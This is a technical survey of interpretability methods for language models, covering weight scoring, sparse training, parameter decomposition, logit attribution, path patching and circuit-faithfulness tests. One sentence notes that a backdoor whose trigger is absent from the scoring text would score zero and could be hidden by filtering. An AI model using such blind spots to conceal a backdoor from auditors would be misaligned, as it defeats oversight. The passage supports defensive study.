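In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out layer normalisation and bias terms, so the matrix products along each path are exact.

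To get units easier to interpret than neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's error back at every position but didn't score that error. They then multiplied out every path between the 4,096 input tokens, the 1,024 positions, the features and the 4,096 output tokens. The resulting virtual weights fall into six families.

| Family | What one weight connects | Weights (millions) |
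|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to an output token | 21.0 |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | A feature to an output token | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An attended token or position to an output token, through one head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An attended token or position to a feature, through one head | 83.9 |
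| QK | Two tokens or positions to one head's attention score | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \text{Var}_p(a) \right]$$

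Here $a$ lists what the weight contributes to each logit, $p$ lists the output probabilities, and $\text{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the contributions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the softmax output nor this variance. The average $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over positions in the training text. The formula approximates how much the output distribution differs with and without the weight, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its matrix form uses the Fisher information of the softmax, so the paper calls the score Fisher effectiveness. The score is in nats, like the model's loss.

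For a weight $w$ that runs from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a single token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, w^2 \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ s^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j) \right]$$

A large weight can therefore score close to zero if its source is rarely active or if its target is very unlikely to come next when the source is active.

**Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

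$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \log\left(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w \, \mathbf{1}_{j=t} \right]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that token is $j$ and 0 otherwise. A positive score means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative score means that it harms them.

The head that copies C shows how the two scores work. In two dimensions nothing can lower only B, but in 256 dimensions other paths can. Suppose those paths leave C with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.003 when the head attends fully to C, and that C comes next. At this position, the useful connection, to C, has an effectiveness of ½ × 1² × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12 nats. The connection to B has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.8² × 0.003 × 0.997, or about 0.001 nats. The weights are 1 and 0.8, but their effectiveness differs by a factor of more than 100. Removing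 the useful connection raises the loss by 0.52 nats. Removing the connection to B lowers the loss by 0.0017 nats, so that connection is harmful but has little effect.

Weights into a feature need more care, because a negative weight may be keeping the feature switched off. An estimate based on the feature's current activation would give such a weight a score of zero. Turner and colleagues instead recomputed the feature's activation without the weight.

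They scored the effectiveness of all 331 million weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes more data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. It also takes much more computation outside the three families that end in logits. They therefore measured helpfulness for the model as a whole only on random samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

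Both scores apply only to the text used to compute them. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, a weight that acts only on the trigger will score zero on both, so filtering by these scores could hide the backdoor.

### When the largest weights mislead

One training text contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the model correctly predicts that "E" comes after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight is harmful whenever it has any effect. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push "utions" down. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible endings in capitals.

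In other cases, the largest weights are the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights are for the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of words in the Latin alphabet. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes this list.

Ranking weights by effectiveness doesn't filter out all the harmful ones. For example, the largest weights of a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages point to Arabic script. The ranking moves those down, but some of the feature's most harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

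The hardest example was a feature that fires on newlines, most strongly inside repeated declarations in languages such as Java. Position affects this feature both through direct weights and through attention, and the two contributions cancel. Across 271 texts, when one rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions, so someone reading only those weights could wrongly conclude that it responds to particular places in the text.

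The most effective weights, by contrast, came from the newline token and other whitespace. The weight from the newline is small and positive, while those from some other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. In code, attention sends the feature a similar signal at all these tokens. The negative weights cancel the signal everywhere except at newlines, so the feature fires only there. Turner and colleagues had to run the model and plot one contribution against the other to find out that the position weights cancel, because a score for a single weight can't show what a second path does.

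### How many weights one can discard

To see how the two scores relate across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from every level of effectiveness. The most effective were all helpful, and in each family the top helpful weight scored at least ten times higher on effectiveness than any harmful one. Very effective weights are therefore safe to treat as part of what the model learned. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so a moderately effective weight could be either.

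Most of the other weights can be removed with little harm to the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss on new text, initially 3.38 nats, by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did more damage at every percentage tested. Removing the least effective 99%, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, seriously harmed the predictions.

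In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so these figures don't mean that the model has only a small useful core. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, the share was tens of percent, or tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model.

Pruning does so little harm because most of these weights help only slightly. In the sample, about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. These shares were calculated by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have a different effect. Even 2.4% of the full set is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters one started with.

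Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score wouldn't help much, and that the problem is the units. A model that needs millions of connections between tokens and features might need far fewer between, say, languages and parts of speech. They also say that their scores don't scale well to the largest models, except the scores for weights that lead directly to logits. Ranking those weights by effectiveness is still practical for an ordinary trained model, and would have removed "utions" from the list for "IN".

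Two other approaches change which weights or parts researchers interpret, and both take a lot of compute. One trains a new model whose weights are easier to interpret, and the other splits the weights of an existing model into new parts.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can't spread one concept over hundreds of stream coordinates.

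They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average. At the same loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. (Small circuits can still be misleading. Drori repeated the work in 2026 and found that some of them don't match what the full model does.)

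The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The first neuron determines where a later attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The circuit has only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without knowing the task.

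In another task, the model has to close one or two square brackets. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The model should therefore make errors when a long list dilutes the average or when an unclosed bracket in an earlier comment raises it. Both predictions were correct, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. This circuit would be hard to find from the weights alone, because its six main channels have 283 connections and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have 1,217 more.

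Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues described the same limit a year later. After pruning, Gao and colleagues took about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

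A sparse model also differs from the model a researcher may want to understand. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

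### Can one explain a single weight?

If sparse training works as intended, each remaining weight should have a role we can describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, found the positions in a text where the predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about where the weight matters.

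To score a guess, they removed the weight everywhere except at the positions that the function picks out, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight active only where the function holds. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, keeping the weight active only at the other positions recovered no more than 0.25, and the function held at no more than half of all positions. The last two conditions rule out functions that succeed only because they hold at nearly every position.

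Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the scoring on ten texts that Gemini hadn't seen, and counted a weight only if it passed reliably.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
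| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Without the new text, about one in eight weights in Pythia-70m would have seemed to have an explanation, and nearly all of those explanations described chance patterns in the sample.

The explanations that hold up are very local. One weight in the Python model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model fires on numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights cover different cases, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The functions look at neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition like "inside an unfinished string", and a weight with such a role counts as unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried four language models for writing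 the functions. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which one was used, but the four models being explained stayed in the same order. A function that passes identifies the inputs on which a weight matters, but it doesn't explain what the weight computes there.

### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained model and looks for better units inside its weight matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

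$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, detects one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. This resembles the singular value decomposition of a head, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and the pieces needn't be orthogonal. The pieces are separated by their effect on the model's output.

A second network learns to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the output depends on each piece at each position. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates together. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter at any one position. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, even when an optimiser has chosen the combination to change it as much as possible. A penalty on pieces that matter too often discourages merging unrelated functions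 into one piece.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) mattered at a given position. Allowing more pieces didn't increase the number in use. In transcoders, by contrast, broad features tend to split into narrower ones as the transcoder grows.

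Most of the pieces examined in the query and key matrices are spread over several attention heads. For example, one query piece responds to forms of "to be" and one key piece to "it", and together they detect phrases like "it is". A researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of this connection.

The decomposition isn't yet an accurate account of the model. With all the pieces active, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces whose estimated importance was above 0.1, it rose to 2.95, which the original model reached after about 11% of its training. The decomposition also completely fails to match the model if the optimiser runs for more steps to find damaging combinations.

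Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They changed the output direction of a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen the task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to emoticons.

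### Decomposing only what one task uses

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the model uses on chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix stays in one large remainder. Training keeps the remainder on for ordinary text and removes it for the chosen inputs, so the decomposed pieces have to produce the output for those inputs without it.

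They decomposed the same four-layer model for CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on other programming languages and on English. The method still required a training run of 50,000 steps, on about 1.6 billion tokens each of CSS and other text.

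Their best evidence comes from a twelve-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model completes both lines correctly. The decomposition found 248 pieces, some of which mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions within two pairs of pieces, and the model wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". The training had never optimised for such a swap, so its success is good evidence that these pieces connect each library to its abbreviation in the original model.

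The narrow target also makes the pieces coarser. In the four-layer model, targeting the two import lines gave 77 pieces, whereas the full decomposition has at least 1,708 active on the same text. Pieces that are always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one, so the pieces depend partly on the choice of inputs.

A second problem arises when the model has two mechanisms for the same job. The decomposition is trained to reproduce the output with as few pieces as possible, so it may keep one mechanism and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with a deliberate duplicate, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts. They found signs of the same problem for CSS but not for the import lines. Removing the pieces to delete an ability from a model could therefore leave a working copy behind.

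## Running part of the network on its own

Sorting or splitting the weights narrows down which of them matter, but it doesn't show what one part of the network does on a particular sentence. That requires the part's real input, which isolation tests get by running the model on the sentence. These tests can examine one component's output, a single connection between two components, or a whole set of components.

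### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how far a component's output pushes a logit by its own path. One runs the model once, takes the vector $c$ that the component added to the stream at the last position, and projects it onto the unembedding:

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \, u_t \cdot c$$

Here $u_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$, with $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean folded in, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation scale recorded during the run. The score for a logit difference uses the difference between two rows, such as those for "Mary" and "John". Since every component has the same $\sigma$, their scores and the embedding's add up to the logit, apart from a constant due to $\beta$. One forward pass is enough to score every component.

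Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the rows for "Mary" and "John" differ by (1, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the logit difference. The outputs of two heads and an MLP add up to (4, 4), and the embedding is zero. The model uses the simpler normalisation of Llama models, which divides by the root mean square. Here $\sigma = \sqrt{(16 + 16)/2} = 4$, so the logit difference is 4/4 = 1.

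| Component | Output | Direct logit attribution | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (6, 0) | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Head B | (−2, 0) | −0.5 | −0.18 |
| MLP | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.41 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 1 | 1.04 |

A component's exact effect is the change in the logit difference after we subtract its output and normalise again. The MLP writes nothing about names, so its attribution is zero, but removing it would lower $\sigma$ to 2.83 and raise the logit difference to 1.41. Unlike the attributions, the exact effects don't add up to the logit difference.

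Baroni and colleagues put this error at 49% for the heads of GPT-2 small. It vanished in a model that they fine-tuned to remove the normalisation. The extra training doesn't explain this, because the error was 58% in a control model that they fine-tuned with the normalisation left in.

Using the derivative of the normalisation doesn't reliably help. In the example, it gives −0.5 for the MLP, which is better than zero, but 0.75 for head A, which is worse than 1.5. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) starts from this derivative and then drops the normalisation. Dropping $\sigma$ leaves the order of the components at one position unchanged but makes scores from different positions hard to compare.

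A head's score also splits by the position it attends to. The part that comes from position $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} \, u_t \cdot \left( A_{Tj} \, W_O W_V \, x_j \right)$$

where $T$ is the last position and $x_j$ the normalised stream at $j$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) breaks down the first token of a model's answer this way, by layer, head and source position. For head 9.9, the split would show whether its push towards "Mary" comes from the position of "Mary" or from somewhere else.

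### When later components cancel the contribution

Direct logit attribution gives a component full credit for the vector it writes, even if a later component removes that vector from the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model. Head 0.2 writes a vector in the first layer, and six of the eight heads in the third layer together remove about 91% of it by writing roughly its negative.

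For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution scores head 0.2 as promoting "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and its score hardly changed, so its output points towards "bottom" largely regardless of the prompt. The scores of four other heads changed sharply under the same test, as expected if those heads use the prompt. Over a sample of ordinary text, the six later heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

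A high score for an early component is therefore weak evidence that it contributes. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push cancels out, and checking the result by replacing the component's output in a full run.

### Isolating one connection

To show that the later heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues cut only the connection between them. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the values those heads read and left it in place for every other component. After the third layer, 91% of head 0.2's output was still in the residual stream, compared with 12% in a normal run.

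Path isolation, usually called path patching, changes the signal along one connection and keeps all other inputs at their original values. Wang and colleagues did this in four forward passes. To test whether an S-inhibition head affects a name mover's queries, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a second sentence, for example one with other names, and record the output of the S-inhibition head.
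3. Run the original sentence with the S-inhibition head's output from step 2 and all other heads fixed at their outputs from step 1. Record the queries that the name mover now computes.
4. Run the original sentence again, insert those queries, and let everything after them recompute.

The change in the logit difference in step 4 measures the effect of that connection. If the receiver in step 3 is the final stream instead of a name mover, the procedure measures the head's direct effect on the logits.

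Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which components the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues froze the heads but not the MLPs, so an influence that reaches the name mover through an MLP still counts as direct. Freezing the MLPs as well would restrict the claim to the residual stream. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing between the two heads. As the paper acknowledges, its score includes routes through other components and doesn't show that the heads communicate directly.

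Path isolation can distinguish mechanisms that look identical when you replace a component's whole output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two cases. In the first, component A influences the output only through component B. In the second, A influences the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Changing A or B changes the output in both cases, but changing the direct connection from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

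The method extends to longer paths. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) makes a separate copy of a component for each later component that uses its output, working back to the input. Researchers can then feed a different input to the copy on a single path without disturbing the others. The paper shows that this matches what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. A deep model has so many paths that researchers need a good guess about which to test.

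### Keep-only tests

A keep-only test removes every component outside a chosen set and checks whether the network still shows the behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studies a language model for proteins, describes it as the inverse of removing one component. The test also works inside a single head, by keeping only the part of its output that fits a proposed description. The result can also depend on which values replace the removed parts.

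In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) made an early comparison of the two approaches that is now mainly of historical interest. They used an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a model that fills in missing words, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and for half of those, removal improved the translations.

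The researchers then kept only the best head in one layer at a time, out of 16 in the translation model or 12 in BERT. For most layers, this reduced performance only slightly. BERT's accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point, and none of its losses was statistically significant. The exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from the French text to the English, where keeping one head lowered the translation score of 36.05 by 13.56 points.

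A single head was enough in these tests only because all the other layers were intact. When Michel and colleagues removed heads throughout the model, starting with the least important, performance fell sharply after about 20% of the heads had been removed from the translation model and 40% from BERT. Keeping only one head in every layer would have meant removing more than 90% of the heads.

A network can also depend heavily on components that can't do the task on their own. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) singles out four of the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. On three of four tasks, removing these heads raised the error rate from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47, where chance is 0.5. Keeping only these four gave chance performance on the same three tasks, as did keeping four random heads. On the fourth task, removing the four heads had little effect, and keeping only them gave an error rate of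 0.48.

A behaviour may also survive because the removed parts never affected it, so the experiment needs a control. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They changed the MLPs of those six layers at the last position of 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

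| Change to the six MLP layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Keep the six and four "always on" neurons, remove the rest | 0.053 |
| Keep only the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |

The "always on" neurons are among the most influential on many kinds of prompt. The last row, the control, shows that the layers matter for this prediction, so the low divergence in the row above means that the six neurons account for most of the layers' effect on it. The rule about "an" is an unusually clean case. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of up to 128 neurons that pass all three tests. They found one for 10.3% of new prompts when the group had to account for at least one layer, and for 3.3% when it had to account for twelve or more.

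### Why one prediction has counts of 53, 13 and 8

Oskin applied attribution, removal and keep-only tests to the same kind of prediction in the model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Each component was one MLP neuron or one of an attention head's 64 value channels, for a total of 46,080. Each prediction was the model's top choice and had a probability of at least 0.3. In the median case, 53 components carried 90% of the prediction, removing the top 13 changed it, and keeping only 8 was enough to produce it.

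The figure of 53 comes from direct logit attribution. Oskin ranked the components by how much each raised the predicted token's logit, then counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. That count depends heavily on how the total is defined. For example, a logit might have five contributions of +2, a thousand of +0.1 and a thousand of −0.1. The small ones cancel, leaving a net total of 10, and the five large ones are enough to exceed 90% of it. Ignoring the signs gives a total of 210, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,795 components.

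| Total used | Count in the example | Median count in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|
| Net, with signs | 5 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 895 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 1,795 | 23,971 |

In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net total. All three counts are correct sums, but the signed count relies on the assumption that the contributions it leaves out would continue to cancel. Changing the 90% threshold matters much less, since raising it to 99% increases the signed count by only about a fifth.

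Removing the top-ranked components tests whether they affect the output. Oskin removed the top contributors at the position of the prediction until the predicted token changed, which took a median of 13 removals. Removing up to 128 random components changed at most 5% of predictions. The predicted token's logit fell by only about half as much as the attribution scores implied, because the removals changed what the remaining components computed.

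For the keep-only test, Oskin set every other neuron and value channel at that position to zero and let the kept ones recompute. The search for a small set started with the components whose joint removal changes the token. If these didn't reproduce the token, the search found the member whose contribution had fallen most and added the components that normally supply its input. Once the set reproduced the token, the search removed every member that wasn't needed.

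Oskin excluded the 12% of 150 predictions for which the token's embedding alone gave the same answer. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, with a median of eight components. Eight random components did not produce the token on any of the 115. The eight with the highest attribution produced it on only 7%, partly because attribution misses components that act through others. When the search failed, it had typically collected hundreds of components without recovering the token, so a large set doesn't automatically recover it. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the typical set had between 2 and 16 components.

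Running 8 components alone can be enough to produce the prediction even though the intact model needs 13. The 13 are needed only as a group, since removing any one of them may not change the prediction. In one 18-component set that Oskin sets out in full, removing a single component from the intact model changed the prediction in just one case. Zeroing everything else also removes the support for rival tokens, so the predicted token can win with less support.

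### Running a traced circuit as a model

One can also keep a set of connections instead of components. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) does this with a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence is generated from a table that gives the probability of each next symbol based only on the current one. The model can predict well either by identifying which training table produced the sequence or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either way, it can use pairs of neighbouring symbols or only the frequencies of single symbols, which gives four strategies.

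They drew the model as a graph with 23 connections. For each connection, they replaced the vector it carries with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections whose effect was above a threshold, replaced all the others with their averages at the same time, and ran the resulting model, which they call a circuit-constrained model.

Running the circuits exposed mistakes in the tracing. Only one of the four circuits needed no changes. Gibson and colleagues removed unnecessary connections from two of the others and added a missing connection to two, so one circuit needed both changes. A connection can look unimportant when removed alone but matter once its alternatives are gone. In the final circuits, removing any connection made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little.

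The tracing also showed that, in this model's circuit for estimating probabilities from pairs, the second attention block's queries and keys both came mainly through the first MLP. The circuit is a kind of induction head, so one would have expected the queries to come from the current symbol and the keys from the first attention block.

The method worked less well for the models trained on 64 and 128 tables. Their circuit for recognising a table from pairs performed poorly on its own and needed many more connections to recover. But when Gibson and colleagues moved the second attention block's output from one sequence to another, the model predicted according to the first sequence's table. They had identified what that block passes on, but the circuit around it was incomplete.

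### What to hold fixed

Every isolation test leaves some quantities at their full-model values, so the kept part doesn't have to compute them. Suppose a test keeps only the name movers and fixes their attention weights at the values from a normal run. The name movers will still attend to "Mary" and copy it, even though the S-inhibition heads that normally direct their attention are off. This shows that name movers can write the answer once their attention weights are set. If the test recomputes the attention weights instead, it also has to keep the S-inhibition heads and whatever they depend on. Direct logit attribution always takes the attention weights as given.

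The normalisation scale can make a kept set of components look better than it is. Removing most of the other components shortens the residual stream vector, which lowers $\sigma$ and increases the effect of whatever remains. In the two-dimensional example, keeping the two heads without the MLP gives a logit difference of 1.41, or 141% of the full model's, although the heads' outputs are unchanged.

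Fixing $\sigma$ avoids this and lets contributions add up, which is why Gibson and colleagues reused the variance from the normal run. The result then depends partly on the removed components, because they helped set that variance. Oskin let $\sigma$ change and measured the difference between the logits of the predicted token and the runner-up. A different $\sigma$ before the unembedding can change the size of that difference but not its sign. Raw logits were less reliable. In the original GPT-2, removing components that supported a token appeared to raise its logit.

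The largest difference comes from the other token positions. Both Oskin and Shilov et al. removed components only at the position of the prediction, so any attention channel in Oskin's sets of eight still reads values that the full model computed at other positions. In the sentence about Mary and John, such a test would leave intact all the heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John". Eight components are enough at one position, but a model with only eight components would not produce the token. When Oskin traced the inputs of the components behind a prediction all the way back, the total was 1 to 3% of the model, or hundreds of components.

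The same applies to any component that a test exempts, such as the MLPs that Wang and colleagues left running when they tested their 26-head circuit.

### Why a sufficient set may not be the one the model uses

Several different sets can pass the same keep-only test. Oskin repeated the search from random starting components, and it succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% before, with the same median set size. When both searches succeeded, the two sets shared on average less than a third of their combined members. A fifth of the pairs shared none, so the two sets in such a pair can't both be the only mechanism behind the prediction.

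The sets depend on the context. When Oskin kept one at a position in a different text, where the model would normally predict something else, the set produced its original token only 7% of the time. This rules out that most sets produce their token regardless of the input, but it doesn't show which of them the full model uses. The search also started with the target token and kept adjusting the set until it produced that token.

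If a set of components passes a keep-only test, it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network is removed and the chosen quantities are held fixed. The same components may contribute little in the full model, either because other components already produce the behaviour or because components that the test removed counteract them.

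## Checking that an isolated part does what it did in the full model

A search for a small set of components that passes a keep-only test can find a mechanism that the full model never uses. There are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 components out of 1,000, and the search rejects a set only if the set's output is wrong. The kept components may receive unusual inputs and compute something new from them.

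*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) points out that similar searches have found parts that do well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. Those networks have learned nothing, so the search must have produced the mechanism.

### Circuits that don't match their model

Drori tested the pruning method that Gao and colleagues use to extract circuits from weight-sparse transformers. The method removes nodes. A node is one neuron, or one coordinate of a layer's output or of a head's queries, keys or values. Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories, and set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits.

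Much of the original work held up. At a given loss, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But a closer comparison showed that the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

One of the tasks was to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense version, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The stories give a model no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, 30 nodes is a small circuit, and someone who saw only its accuracy would wrongly think it explained something the model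 had learned.

The circuit for the real pronoun task used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept are strongly active on names and almost inactive on everything else. A description of this circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

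Some nodes also changed their role. Drori compared their activations on the same sentences in the pruned circuit and in the full model.

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A node in the first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in the second layer | At the last word, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last word, doesn't depend on the first name |
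| An MLP output in the second layer | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last word, doesn't separate questions from statements |

The most serious mismatch appeared in a simplified version of indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences whose two names have opposite genders. On these sentences, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name works as well as choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the second rule gives "her".

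The full model was right 89% of the time with opposite genders and 81% of the time with the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss to count. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. These circuits implemented the wrong rule, and the search data could not have revealed the error.

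### How layer normalisation makes a few nodes look sufficient

As in other keep-only tests, normalisation amplifies what remains in a pruned circuit because it divides by a smaller scale. Suppose that 100 nodes each write 1 unit in the direction that raises the logit of "she", and the rest of the model writes 300 units at right angles to it. Their sum has length $\sqrt{100^2 + 300^2} \approx 316$, so the useful direction makes up 100/316, or 0.32, of its length. If a circuit keeps five of those nodes and 5 units of everything else, the sum has length 7.1 and the useful direction makes up 5/7.1, or 0.71. After normalisation, the five nodes raise the logit more than twice as much as the original hundred did.

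We can control for this by freezing the normalisation scales at their values from the full model's run on the same inputs. In the example, the five nodes would then contribute 5/316, a twentieth of the full model's effect. When Drori froze the scales during pruning, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that the search without freezing had relied on the rescaling.

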